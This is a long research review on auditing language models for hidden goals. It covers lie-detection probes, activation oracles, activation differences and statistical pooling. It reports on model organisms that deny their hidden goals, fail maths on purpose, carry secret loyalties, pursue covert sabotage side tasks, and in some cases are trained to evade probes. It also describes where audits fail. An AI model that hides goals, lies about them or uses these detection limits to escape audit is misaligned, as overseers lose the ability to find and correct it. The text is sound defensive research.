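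The researchers tested two probes on these models. The Apollo probe learns from statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the point where the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. A third detector ignores the activations and looks at the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions. These are the median results, with balanced accuracy meaning the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed:

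| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.91 | 0.75 | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 | 0.75 | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 85% | 50% |

The Apollo probe still scored a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time (AUROC 0.75), but its decisions were barely better than chance because Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold on ordinary chatbot answers, which didn't suit the new models. Detectors of hidden messages in images have the same problem when the kind of image changes.

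Cooney and colleagues also gave ordinary models the gender instructions in a prompt, to test whether the training or the behaviour caused the drop. The Did-You-Lie probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on these models, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop. The other two detectors also did badly on the prompted models, and may be unsuited to this kind of behaviour.

A language model that read the written reasoning had the highest balanced accuracy, 82 per cent, but the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the secret. They concluded that lie detectors might be useful as one of several auditing tools, but could not support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95 per cent probability".

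### The same denial from two models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026) reported much better results on seven of the same organisms and an eighth that they made themselves. Their model promotes Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power, but only when a line in the system prompt identifies the customer as an enterprise. It denies having any such goal. When the line says the customer is on the free tier, it behaves like the original model.

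In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one had it. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so nobody could have told from the transcripts which model was lying. A probe on the activations separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the true denials.

That was the best case. The researchers also tested each model separately, comparing its denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals that it didn't have. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after each denial and measured how the probe's score differed between a "Yes" and a "No". In the last column, the conversation also included an earlier example of the model acting on its goal:

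| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false alarms | AUROC after an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.98 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.99 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.88 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.93 |
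| Fails mathematics questions | 0.63 | 5% | 0.93 |

The median AUROC without an example was 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent the probe caught a median of only 40 per cent of the lies. If only 1 per cent of denials were lies, most of the probe's alarms would be false. The probe had a higher AUROC on the self-promoting model than on the one that assumes the user is a woman, but it caught far fewer of the self-promoting model's lies. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

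The researchers also compared the model's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes" to the same follow-up question. This required no training and matched the probe's median AUROC of 0.91. The probabilities therefore contained information that the models' denials hid, and auditors with access to the probabilities could detect it without a probe.

A high AUROC can also come from a shortcut. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes for malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. Such probes can reach AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98, but simple statistics about the conversation alone scored 0.91 to 0.98, mostly because the malicious instructions tended to appear at certain positions. Testing on new examples doesn't reveal the problem if they have the same pattern. In the test of two models, a probe might respond to some other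 difference between them. In the tests on a single model, it might respond to the subject of the question, since the lies and the honest denials concerned different goals.

### Why did the two teams get different results?

The teams used different training data and probes. Cooney and colleagues trained the Did-You-Lie probe only on lies about which country a famous city is in. It read a single layer at a single token. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contained a falsehood evident from the conversation itself. In a typical example, an assistant gives a false answer, then says yes when the user asks whether it answered accurately. Their main probe was a small neural network that combined six layers and every token of the final exchange. It had about 7.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with 5,121 for a linear probe on one layer of the same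 model.

On the seven shared organisms, the median AUROC was 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.94 for the new one. Hollinsworth and colleagues then trained simple single-layer probes on the new data, with medians of 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer. The new data alone therefore raised the median by about 0.11 at the best layer and by little or nothing at the worst, and the larger probe added the rest. This division is rough because the teams also asked different questions and used different honest answers for comparison.

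The 0.94 is also somewhat inflated, because the probe's input for each denial included the model's reasoning, which mentioned the goal. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, the median for the same seven organisms was 0.90. On the model that fails mathematics questions, the older probe did slightly better than the new one.

More training data can greatly improve some probes. In a separate test on sabotage by AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set from about 39,000 transcripts to 153,000. AUROC rose by less than 0.01 for most probes, but by 0.175 for one type on one of the largest models. An auditor who had tried only the smaller training set would have underestimated the evidence in the activations. The image detectors that performed near chance on small payloads may also have had too little training data.

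Such probes can fail on models trained to evade them, although researchers in a June 2026 study restored detection by changing the test prompts.

### Goals that are present but inactive

The Bird Labs model allows an unusually clean test of an activation condition, because its weights stay the same and only one line of the prompt changes. The probe caught 94 per cent of the denials when the customer was an enterprise, but only 2 per cent, about the same as its false-alarm rate, when the customer was on the free tier. The questions concerned the same goal in both cases, which is evidence against the idea that the probe was merely reacting to questions about Bird Labs.

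The probe was right not to flag the free-tier denials under the researchers' definition, because the model doesn't have the goal of promoting Bird Labs there and so its denials may not be lies. But the probe would give the wrong answer to an auditor who wants to know whether the model will ever promote Bird Labs. Its AUROC on the free tier was still above chance, at about 0.75. A weak trace of the inactive goal may remain, or the subject of the questions may have some effect after all.

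The results for the mathematics model also support this. Its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included one of its answers to a mathematics question, and every other organism's AUROC rose at least slightly. An Activation Oracle, a different kind of detector, also did worst on the mathematics model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal until something in the conversation makes the goal relevant. Auditors could prompt a model to act on a goal before asking about it, but only if they had some idea which subject to raise.

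Goals supplied in a prompt raise a similar problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary job and a secret side task, such as sending $5,000 to a stranger's account while repaying the user's friends. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. However, they counted a step as positive only once the agent had begun the side task. Earlier steps counted as negative, even though the secret instruction was already in the prompt. A probe that detected the goal before the agent acted on it would have scored worse, so the result measures how well probes detect sabotage in progress.

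### Activation Oracles

A probe scores one property that the auditor chose in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to give written answers to questions about another model's activations. They run the suspect model on a prompt and record its activations. They then ask the oracle a question, such as what secret word the suspect model is hiding. Placeholder tokens come before the question, and they add the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those positions.

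The oracle starts as a copy of the suspect's original model. The researchers fine-tuned it on about a million examples in which it had to answer questions about system prompts, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, or predict the words just before or after a passage. None of the examples used activations from a fine-tuned model.

One test of the oracle used models that play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. From the activations alone, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier technique that looked inside the model. The word was sometimes detectable even though about 90 per cent of these models' training data was ordinary chat. In another test, models followed encoded instructions that they had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified these instructions 59 per cent of the time,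 compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier technique.

Such results can be hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and infer its answer from that text, in which case the auditor could have read the transcript instead. Tests on denials reduce this problem because the text of a denial doesn't reveal whether it is true.

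Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a more recent oracle on the denials of their eight organisms. Its AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the mathematics model to 1.00 for the Bird Labs model. On the two models that make assumptions about the user's gender, it scored 0.98 and 0.99, where their probe had scored 0.83 and 0.81. The activations therefore contained evidence that the probe had missed. The oracle had the advantage of reading all 64 layers at every position, and it took much more compute to run.

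### Comparing a model with its original

Auditors who have the original model can subtract its activations from those of the fine-tuned version. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* did this for 33 model organisms, running both versions on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaging the difference at each of the first five tokens. The content of individual texts largely cancels out in the average, leaving any shift that fine-tuning caused in all of them.

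They used two techniques to turn this average into words. As its last step, a language model normally converts the final layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to activations from an earlier layer, or to the difference between two models' activations, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope inserts the activations into a short prompt and records which token the model predicts next. Patchscope worked better. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, it produced words such as "culinary".

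A language model then acted as the auditor. With these results and five exchanges with the models, it identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the organisms. Without the results, it did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 exchanges. It did worse on specific details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30 per cent of the organisms with the activation differences and for 1 per cent without them.

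Adding just one unrelated training text for every ten about the topic significantly weakened these traces. With equal amounts of each, the auditor's average grade never rose above 2, roughly the grade for naming the topic. Fine-tuning on a broad range of conversations, as companies do to produce a chatbot, left little or no readable trace. A goal that arose during such training might be much less visible than the planted ones.

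To test what the shift does, Minder and colleagues also ran the fine-tuned model while restoring the original model's value along the direction of the shift. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning texts in all three models tested, and improved predictions on ordinary web text in two of them. These results support their suspicion that much of the trace is overfitting.

Westphal and colleagues, whose models leak secrets from the prompt through their choice of words, tested whether linear probes could read the secret itself from the activations. Any model's activations may contain some information about a secret in its prompt, so they trained probes on both the leaking models and the originals. In the later layers, the probes were up to 33 per cent more accurate on the leaking models. A plausible reason is that a leaking model must use the secret to choose its next word, while an ordinary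 model need not. The gap remained when the models used a code designed so that nobody could recover the secret from the output. The 33 per cent figure is the highest among several models, and training the probes requires knowing the secret.

### A panel of other models as the reference

Auditors often don't have a version of the model from before it had the hidden goal. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead compare the suspect model with a panel of four others. They first train a dictionary of 65,536 patterns, called features, so that adding up a small number of them approximately reproduces the panel's activations on any text. They then fit these features to the suspect's activations as closely as possible and train a second dictionary on what is left over. This fit should remove most of what the suspect shares with the panel.

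They planted three objectives in each of two models: advertising a fictional dessert, defending the ancient theory that the planets move in epicycles, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked the leftover features by how much more active each was in conversations about the objective than in control conversations. A feature matching the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. They also tried two standard methods in one of the models, and the best matching features ranked 12th and 9th. Suppressing the six highest-ranked features stopped the models from expressing the objective at all, so these features were involved in the behaviour.

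This was an easy test in some respects. The models expressed their objectives in every audit conversation, and the ranking used conversations chosen to bring the objectives out. The method would also miss a hidden goal shared by every model on the panel, because it would count as normal in the first dictionary.

The choice of panel can also make an unaltered model look suspicious. Wu and Che replaced the activations of an ordinary Qwen model with their reconstruction and measured how much its predictions changed. The KL divergence was about 0.18 when the panel included Qwen and 1.25 when it didn't. For Mistral, the other model they held out, it was 0.43. A large leftover may therefore mean only that the panel contains no similar model.

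### How realistic are the test models?

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered deliberately, which can damage the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that a good model organism should keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and produce natural-looking writing and activations. Many don't meet this standard. For example, one published set of models had learned to decide whether to buy a car with a single "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them.

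Wang and colleagues found that hidden behaviours tended to be easier to read with the logit lens in models with less of this damage, by several measures. They examined 19 versions of a small model with harmless planted quirks, such as false beliefs about baking. Success with the logit lens had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 0.61 with the quality of the model's conversation, and 0.58 with how closely its written reasoning resembled the original model's.

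Wang and colleagues found a similar result when they retrained 80 of the car-buying models on pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage than training them to imitate fixed answers. The hidden decision rule became easier to recover with the logit lens in the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. One possible explanation is that harsh fine-tuning disrupts the model's usual way of turning activations into words, which the logit lens relies on.

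These results count against a simple rule that a model closer to its original is harder to read. They don't contradict the theoretical limit on detection, because that limit depends on how far the distribution of activations has moved, which a knowledge test doesn't measure. It may be easy to tell that a badly damaged model has been altered but hard to tell for what purpose. A model with normal abilities can still have a clear trace of one goal.

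But the relationship is not consistent. Wang and colleagues trained more models with biases in medical reasoning and examined 163 of them with a refinement of the logit lens. The lens revealed more about a racial bias in models with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49), but less about a gender bias in models that conversed better (−0.40). All of these findings are correlations, so some other consequence of the training methods might explain them.

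The two groups also disagree about how to make model organisms more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that adding ordinary chat made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added data. They advise against adding chat without a specific reason, and recommend shrinking the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights instead. In one model with an age bias, they could shrink the changes by 20 per cent without weakening the bias. If the evidence in the activations shrinks with the square of the change, as it does for altered pixels, this reduction would remove about a third of the evidence.

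Researchers can also study deceptive behaviour that nobody planted for research. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. On models with at least 9 billion parameters, their probes separated deceptive answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 after a follow-up question. But they tested the probes only on answers that another language model had rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful, which excluded between 81 and 92 per cent of each model's answers.

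## How far can many weak signals be added up?

Most detectors of hidden goals score one answer or one denial at a time, and for subtle goals that score may be little better than a guess. But auditors can ask a model many questions and combine the scores. Steganalysts call this pooling and have had a theory of it since 2006.

### A payload spread over many pictures

In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagines a criminal with a large collection of innocent pictures on his computer. He splits a secret into small pieces and hides them across many of the pictures, which Ker calls batch steganography. The police seize the computer and run a detector on every picture. Even a good detector flags some clean pictures, so a large collection will produce many alarms whether or not its owner has hidden anything. In pooled steganalysis, the police combine all the scores to decide whether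 the collection as a whole contains hidden data, without necessarily identifying which pictures contain it.

Suppose the sender divides M bits equally among N pictures. Each picture's score rises in proportion to M/N, so the sum of the scores rises in proportion to M, while the random error in that sum grows as √N. The total that the sender can safely hide therefore grows as √N, just as the amount that can be safely hidden in a single picture grows as the square root of its number of pixels.

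Ker tested this on 14,000 photographs, using least-significant-bit replacement to hide the payload. Detection was unreliable with ten pictures when the payload took up 1 per cent of the collection's capacity, and with 1,000 pictures when it took up 0.1 per cent. In both cases, detection improved rapidly with more pictures. Detecting a payload a tenth as dense therefore required about 100 times as many pictures, as the square-root relationship predicts.

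The warden can pool evidence by counting how many pictures have a positive score, averaging the scores, or comparing how probable the whole set of scores would be with and without a payload. The safest way to divide the payload depends on which method the warden uses, and Ker found that spreading it as thinly as possible is often not the best choice. Neither side therefore has one fixed strategy that is always best. In his 2010 slides, Ker still listed good pooling strategies as unknown.

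Averaging also works less well when a few clean pictures get extreme scores. In Ker's photographs, extreme scores were so common that the best-fitting curve had infinite variance. If scores follow that curve, averaging four times as many pictures would reduce the noise by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2.

### Why k answers multiply the separation by √k

The same argument applies to answers from a language model. Suppose a detector's scores average 0 for an ordinary model and d for a suspect one, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between one random score from each model then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

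AUROC for one answer = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations.

Now add up the scores of k answers. The averages become 0 and kd. If the answers are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the sum is k and its standard deviation is √k. The separation in standard deviations is therefore

kd / √k = d√k

and the AUROC is Φ(d√k/√2). With d = 0.1, one answer gives an AUROC of 0.53, which is close to useless. A hundred answers give 0.76 and a thousand give 0.99.

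In practice, some observations carry more evidence than others. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) uses a more general formula, in which the square of the pooled separation is the sum of the squares of the individual separations. This assumes that the warden knows how much each picture's score would shift and weights the scores accordingly. A picture whose score doesn't shift adds nothing to the sum.

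In Dworetzky and Fridrich's experiments with modern detectors, the safe payload grew faster than the square root of the number of pictures. For collections of 16 to 4,096 pictures, it grew as the number of pictures to a power between 0.72 and 0.85 when the sender and the warden used the same detector. They attribute this to photographs whose scores hardly change when a payload is added, which a sender can seek out. Growth was usually slower when the warden used a different detector, even a weaker one. The equivalent for a hidden goal would be questions that don't activate it, although a model can't choose its questions the way a sender chooses pictures.

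### Reading a hidden intention from harmless answers

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) applied pooling to hidden intentions given in a prompt. The detector was a base model, a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. According to a theory called the persona selection model, assistant training mostly selects one of the many characters the base model has already learned to imitate. If so, the base model might recognise the traces of a character in an assistant's writing.

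Amram used a hidden prompt to tell Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small open-weight assistant, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest because the situation offered no opportunity for harm. Other versions secretly wanted to become the user's closest friend, or loved owls, eagles or trains, and one had no hidden prompt. The assistants wrote two or three sentences in response to each of 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. They also continued lists of random numbers, a kind of data that can pass on a preference for an animal when a model is trained on it.

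Amram then used word filters to remove answers that mentioned animals, nature or trains, or used words such as "harm" and "secret". Another copy of Olmo rejected answers that seemed harmful or different from an ordinary assistant's. The secret desire apparently caused no misbehaviour. When Amram gave the assistant easy chances to do harm, 5.8 per cent of its answers were harmful, the same rate as without the hidden prompt.

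To score an answer, the base model calculates its probability twice. The first time, the text begins with a short description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user (A). The second time, it begins with the alternative (B), such as an assistant that simply reads messages and replies. The score is

Λ = ln P(answer | A) − ln P(answer | B)

and a positive value favours A. Amram added up the scores of 10 or 30 answers and used no labelled examples. For comparison, Olmo and GPT-4.1 acted as prompted classifiers. They saw both candidate system prompts and one answer at a time and had to say which assistant wrote it, and Amram summed their scores in the same way.

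These are the AUROCs, with predictions calculated from the single-answer figures by the √k rule:

| Comparison | Base model, 1 answer | Predicted for 30 | Base model, 30 answers | Prompted classifiers, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains, numbers | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.61 and 0.68 |
| Owls or trains, text | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.85 and 0.87 |
| Owls or eagles, numbers | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 and 0.77 |
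| Owls or eagles, text | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.53 and 0.69 |
| Owls or no prompt, numbers | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.02 and 0.21 |
| Secret harm or no prompt, text | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.36 and 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friend, text | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.64 at best |

For owls and trains in number sequences, an AUROC of 0.62 implies a separation of about 0.43 standard deviations. Multiplying this by √30 gives about 2.4, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95. Amram measured 0.96. The other predictions are also close, except for owls and eagles in text, where the measurement has an uncertainty of 0.07.

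The fit is good partly because of the experiment's design. Each group contained answers to 30 different questions, and the assistant wrote each answer in a separate conversation, so the observations were about as independent as an auditor could hope for. The experiment does establish that innocent-looking answers contained a faint but consistent signal, and that a capable model mostly failed to find it when asked.

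### Where the signal ran out

Adding up scores helps only if they contain some signal. When the assistants with the two secret intentions wrote number sequences, the base model's AUROC for 30 sequences was 0.52, which is indistinguishable from guessing. When the comparison was between the owl prompt and no prompt, the AUROC reached only 0.70. By the √k rule, an auditor would need roughly 300 sequences to raise that to 0.95.

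Some of the signal in the written answers was probably ordinary word choice. When Amram also told the owl and eagle assistants not to mention their animals, the AUROC for telling their answers apart fell to 0.56. Ten answers were enough to distinguish the original owl assistant from the unprompted one with an AUROC of 1.00. The owl assistant wrote in the first person in 56 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 per cent for the unprompted one.

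The answers also contained far more evidence than the base model extracted. When Amram scored them with the assistant that wrote them, using its real prompts, the AUROC for distinguishing secret harm from no prompt was 0.97 from a single answer. That implies a separation about six times the base model's, so the base model would need nearly 40 answers to match it. In this case, a better detector would need far fewer questions. But an auditor could use this one only if they already had the exact prompts and access to the assistant's probabilities.

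Qwen2.5's base model, which comes from another family, could also detect some of the signal. It told Olmo's answers under the "secret harm" prompt from its answers under no prompt with an AUROC of 0.82, while Qwen2.5's assistant version reached only 0.61 despite having the exact prompts. The signal also persisted when Amram trained new copies of Olmo on the filtered answers and questioned them without a hidden prompt. The base model could still tell copies trained on the "secret harm" answers from copies trained on ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.94, although the first group behaved no worse.

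That last result makes it less clear what the method detects. If a secret desire changes a model's style but not its actions, a high AUROC doesn't establish that the model has a goal it would act on. Amram also tested only models with 7 billion parameters, and gave them the intentions through prompts rather than training.

### Answers that are not independent

The √k rule depends on errors that cancel. Errors that several answers share don't cancel, for example when the answers come from the same conversation or concern the same subject. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the pooled separation is

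d √[k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

which can never exceed d/√ρ, however large k becomes.

Even a small correlation between answers makes detection harder. With ρ = 0.05, 30 answers provide only as much evidence as about 12 independent ones, and the predicted AUROC for owls and trains drops from 0.95 to 0.86. An unlimited number of answers would be equivalent to only 20 independent ones, with an AUROC of about 0.91. The tokens within one answer are probably much more strongly correlated, so auditors gain more from asking about a new subject than from getting a longer answer to the same question.

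### A wrong reference gets worse with more data

Pooling can also make a small, consistent error look like strong evidence. Suppose the detector scores every answer from an innocent model 0.1 standard deviations too high, and the auditor has set the threshold for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. With one answer, the true rate is 6 per cent. But the total error grows in proportion to k and the noise only to √k, so the rate rises to 26 per cent with 100 answers and 94 per cent with 1,000. An AUROC calculated on models with the same error would not reveal this, because the error raises innocent and guilty scores equally.

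Ker encountered this problem in 2006 with a detector that estimated how much of a picture's capacity the payload occupied. On his main set of photographs, its average error was only 0.00018, but on some other pictures, such as colour ones that had never been compressed, it was 0.005 or more. The warden can't distinguish an error of 0.005 from a real payload occupying 0.5 per cent of every picture, so a large collection of clean pictures would almost certainly trigger an alarm. Ker observed that researchers had considered such small errors unimportant when examining one picture at a time.

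Amram's scores have a similar defect. In theory, if secret harm and no prompt were equally likely beforehand, a total score of 10 makes secret harm about 22,000 times as likely as no prompt. Amram compared the scores with the correct answers and found that they greatly overstated the evidence, and that a score of zero did not correspond to even odds. With the correction fitted for 30 answers, a total of 10 means only about a 44 per cent probability of secret harm.

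The wrong comparison can even reverse the result. Amram also compared a general description of an assistant with a hidden intention against the neutral description. This scored the owl assistant, which had no secret, as more secretive than the one that wanted to harm the user. The AUROC for picking out the harmful assistant was 0.35 with one answer, 0.11 with ten and 0.01 with 30, so more data made the detector more consistently wrong. The prompted classifiers that scored 0.02 and 0.21 in the table also had their rankings reversed. An AUROC of 0.02 would be excellent if the auditor knew to reverse the classifier's answers, but the auditor would need labelled examples to find that out.

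Ker's first remedy is to estimate the largest plausible innocent error and subtract it from the scores, which leaves the warden unable to detect payloads smaller than that. Another remedy is to measure the error on covers of the right kind. Amram did the equivalent by prompting the audited model with each candidate intention and scoring the answers, which removed most of the miscalibration. Corrections taken from a different model or a different pair of intentions did not work. The successful correction was a best case because the prompted model was exactly the one under audit. A model that acquired a goal in training may not behave like a copy given the same goal in a prompt.

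Auditors could also look for outliers. *Steganographer Identification* (2019), a tutorial, describes methods that compare many people's collections of pictures and treat the person whose collection differs most from the others as the likely sender of hidden messages. An error that affects everyone equally cancels out in the comparison. For language models, the group could be a panel like Wu and Che's, but an innocent model can also stand out there if it is unusual.

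### How many alarms are true?

As with hidden messages, false alarms matter most when hidden goals are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about systems that watch for computer break-ins.

In its best test, the probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues caught 94 per cent of lies and flagged 3 per cent of true denials. Suppose an auditor uses an equally accurate detector on 100,000 models, and one in 1,000 has a hidden goal. The detector would catch 94 of the 100 models with hidden goals, but it would also flag 2,997 of the 99,900 models without them. About 3 per cent of the 3,091 alarms would be correct.

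The test is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of a hidden goal from 0.1 to 3 per cent, but an alarm can only be a reason to investigate further. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent for half of the alarms to be true at the same detection rate.

Searches for hidden messages have faced the same difficulty, because even a low alarm rate leaves many pictures to investigate when a search covers millions. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, analysed two million pictures from eBay and found no hidden messages. They then scanned a million more from Usenet, an older network of discussion groups. According to LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography*, their software marked about 20,000 of these, or 2 per cent, as suspicious, and they tried 1.8 million words and phrases as possible passwords for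 some of them.

Pooling can reduce false alarms quickly if the evidence is independent. With a separation of 0.43 per answer, as for owls and trains, an auditor would need about 63 answers to catch 94 per cent of cases with 3 per cent false alarms. Reducing false alarms to 0.09 per cent would take about 117 answers, less than twice as many. Both estimates depend on the scores following a bell curve even at the extremes, and Ker's photographs show that they may not.

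Repeated testing has the same effect. If an auditor flags only the models that fail every one of several independent tests, the numbers for the same 100,000 models are:

| Tests failed | Compromised models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 2,997 | 3% |
| 2 | 88 | 90 | 50% |
| 3 | 83 | 3 | 97% |

Whether these numbers are realistic depends on why innocent models fail. If they fail by chance, a second test clears most of them. But some may fail because of their unusual style or training, and those will fail again. If this were true of 1 per cent of innocent models, about 1,000 of them would remain under suspicion after any number of tests, ten times the number of models that have a hidden goal.

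## How much depends on knowing what to look for?

The pooling calculations assumed a detector that already gives slightly higher scores to models with a hidden goal. To build one, auditors need some idea of what the goal does to the model. People looking for messages hidden in photographs could aim a targeted detector at a known flaw or train a universal one on many statistics. The probes that did well at detecting hidden goals were mostly tested on goals the researchers already knew. Auditors who don't know the goal have to look for any unusual change, and many unusual changes occur by chance.

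### A shift in a known or an unknown direction

We can calculate how much harder detection is when auditors don't know what to look for. Suppose they record d activations for each prompt and transform them so that, in an ordinary model, each activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and no two are correlated. Each prompt then gives a point with d coordinates, and a hidden goal moves the average position of these points by a distance s in some direction.

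If the auditors know the direction, they measure how far each point lies along it. These scores have a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for the ordinary model and s for the suspect. As before, pooling n prompts increases the separation to s√n standard deviations, which reaches three when

n = (3/s)²

For s = 0.1, that is 900 prompts.

If the auditors don't know the direction, they can average the n points and measure how far the result lies from zero. Even in an ordinary model, chance moves the average a little along every coordinate. The squared distance, multiplied by n, then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). A hidden goal adds ns² to it, and this addition reaches three standard deviations when

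ns² = 3√(2d)

With d = 4,096, the right-hand side is about 272, so the auditors need about 27,000 prompts, or 30 times as many. The factor of 30 is √(2d)/3, so it doesn't depend on the size of the shift, and it would double if the auditors recorded four times as many activations.

*Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) reports that any reliable test was already known to need a number of samples proportional to √d/s². The paper's own test achieves this by splitting the samples into two halves, averaging each half, multiplying the two averages coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products. The random errors in the two halves are independent, so their products mostly cancel in the sum, while the shift contributes s². *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) notes that the test based on squared distance has the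 best possible worst case, meaning that if each test is judged on the direction it handles worst, no other test has a better chance of detecting a shift of a given size.

### Rough guesses and long lists

Auditors will usually have some idea of the direction without knowing it exactly. If their guess is at an angle to the true direction, they see only part of the shift, and the number of prompts they need rises to 900 divided by the square of the angle's cosine. A guess 60 degrees off needs 3,600 prompts, and even a guess 79 degrees off does better than the test that uses no direction. But a direction picked at random is useless, because in 4,096 dimensions it typically captures about 1/64 of the shift, and the auditors would need 3.7 million prompts.

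They could also draw up a list of candidate directions and test the same recordings against each one. They would have to raise the threshold, because a longer list gives chance more opportunities to produce a high score. The table keeps the overall false-alarm rate for a list the same as for one direction at three standard deviations:

| What the auditors know | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| The exact direction | 900 |
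| The direction is one of 4,096 candidates | 2,500 |
| The direction is one of a million candidates | 3,500 |
| Nothing | 27,000 |

The length of the list matters little as long as the right direction is on it. Arias-Castro and colleagues make a similar comparison for a signal in only one of p coordinates. The squared-distance test can detect the signal only if its size is at least about the fourth root of p. A test based on the largest single coordinate needs a size of only about √(2 log p), which grows far more slowly with p.

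These figures assume that the prompts give independent evidence and that the auditors know the ordinary model's average exactly. If they have to estimate that average from an equal number of samples, they need about 54,000 prompts for each model, according to the formula in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (2010). *Finite Sample t-Tests for High-Dimensional Means* (2022) gives a formula by which a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of activations would raise the requirement from 27,000 prompts to about 176,000, unless the auditors knew the correlations well enough to remove them first.

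Innocent changes are harder to deal with than a shortage of samples. If harmless fine-tuning also moves the average by 0.1, a test without a known direction will flag it as readily as a hidden goal, however many prompts the auditors use. Knowing which direction to test makes this mistake much less likely, because an innocent shift in an unrelated direction would have to be about 64 times as large as the hidden goal's to have the same typical effect on the score.

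### An audit at five levels of knowledge

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger, measured how much auditors' knowledge matters when they can only question a model. The models in the study secretly favour one politician. They encourage harmful acts that would benefit that politician, but only when a user already holds relevant extreme views. The three main models, which have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of conversations with such users. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations where the user did not hold such views and 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

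The researchers tried five simple techniques, such as asking the model directly, writing the first words of its answer for it, and having it write the user's side of the conversation. They adapted the prompts to what the auditors were supposed to know:

| What the auditors know | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
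| When this model's loyalty takes effect | 0% |
| Whom the model favours, but not when | 17% |

Each rate comes from 30 answers, so a true rate of nearly 10 per cent could still have produced a zero. But the rate was zero for every technique and every model in the first three rows. Knowing the activation condition didn't help, probably because the loyalty also depends on naming the right politician.

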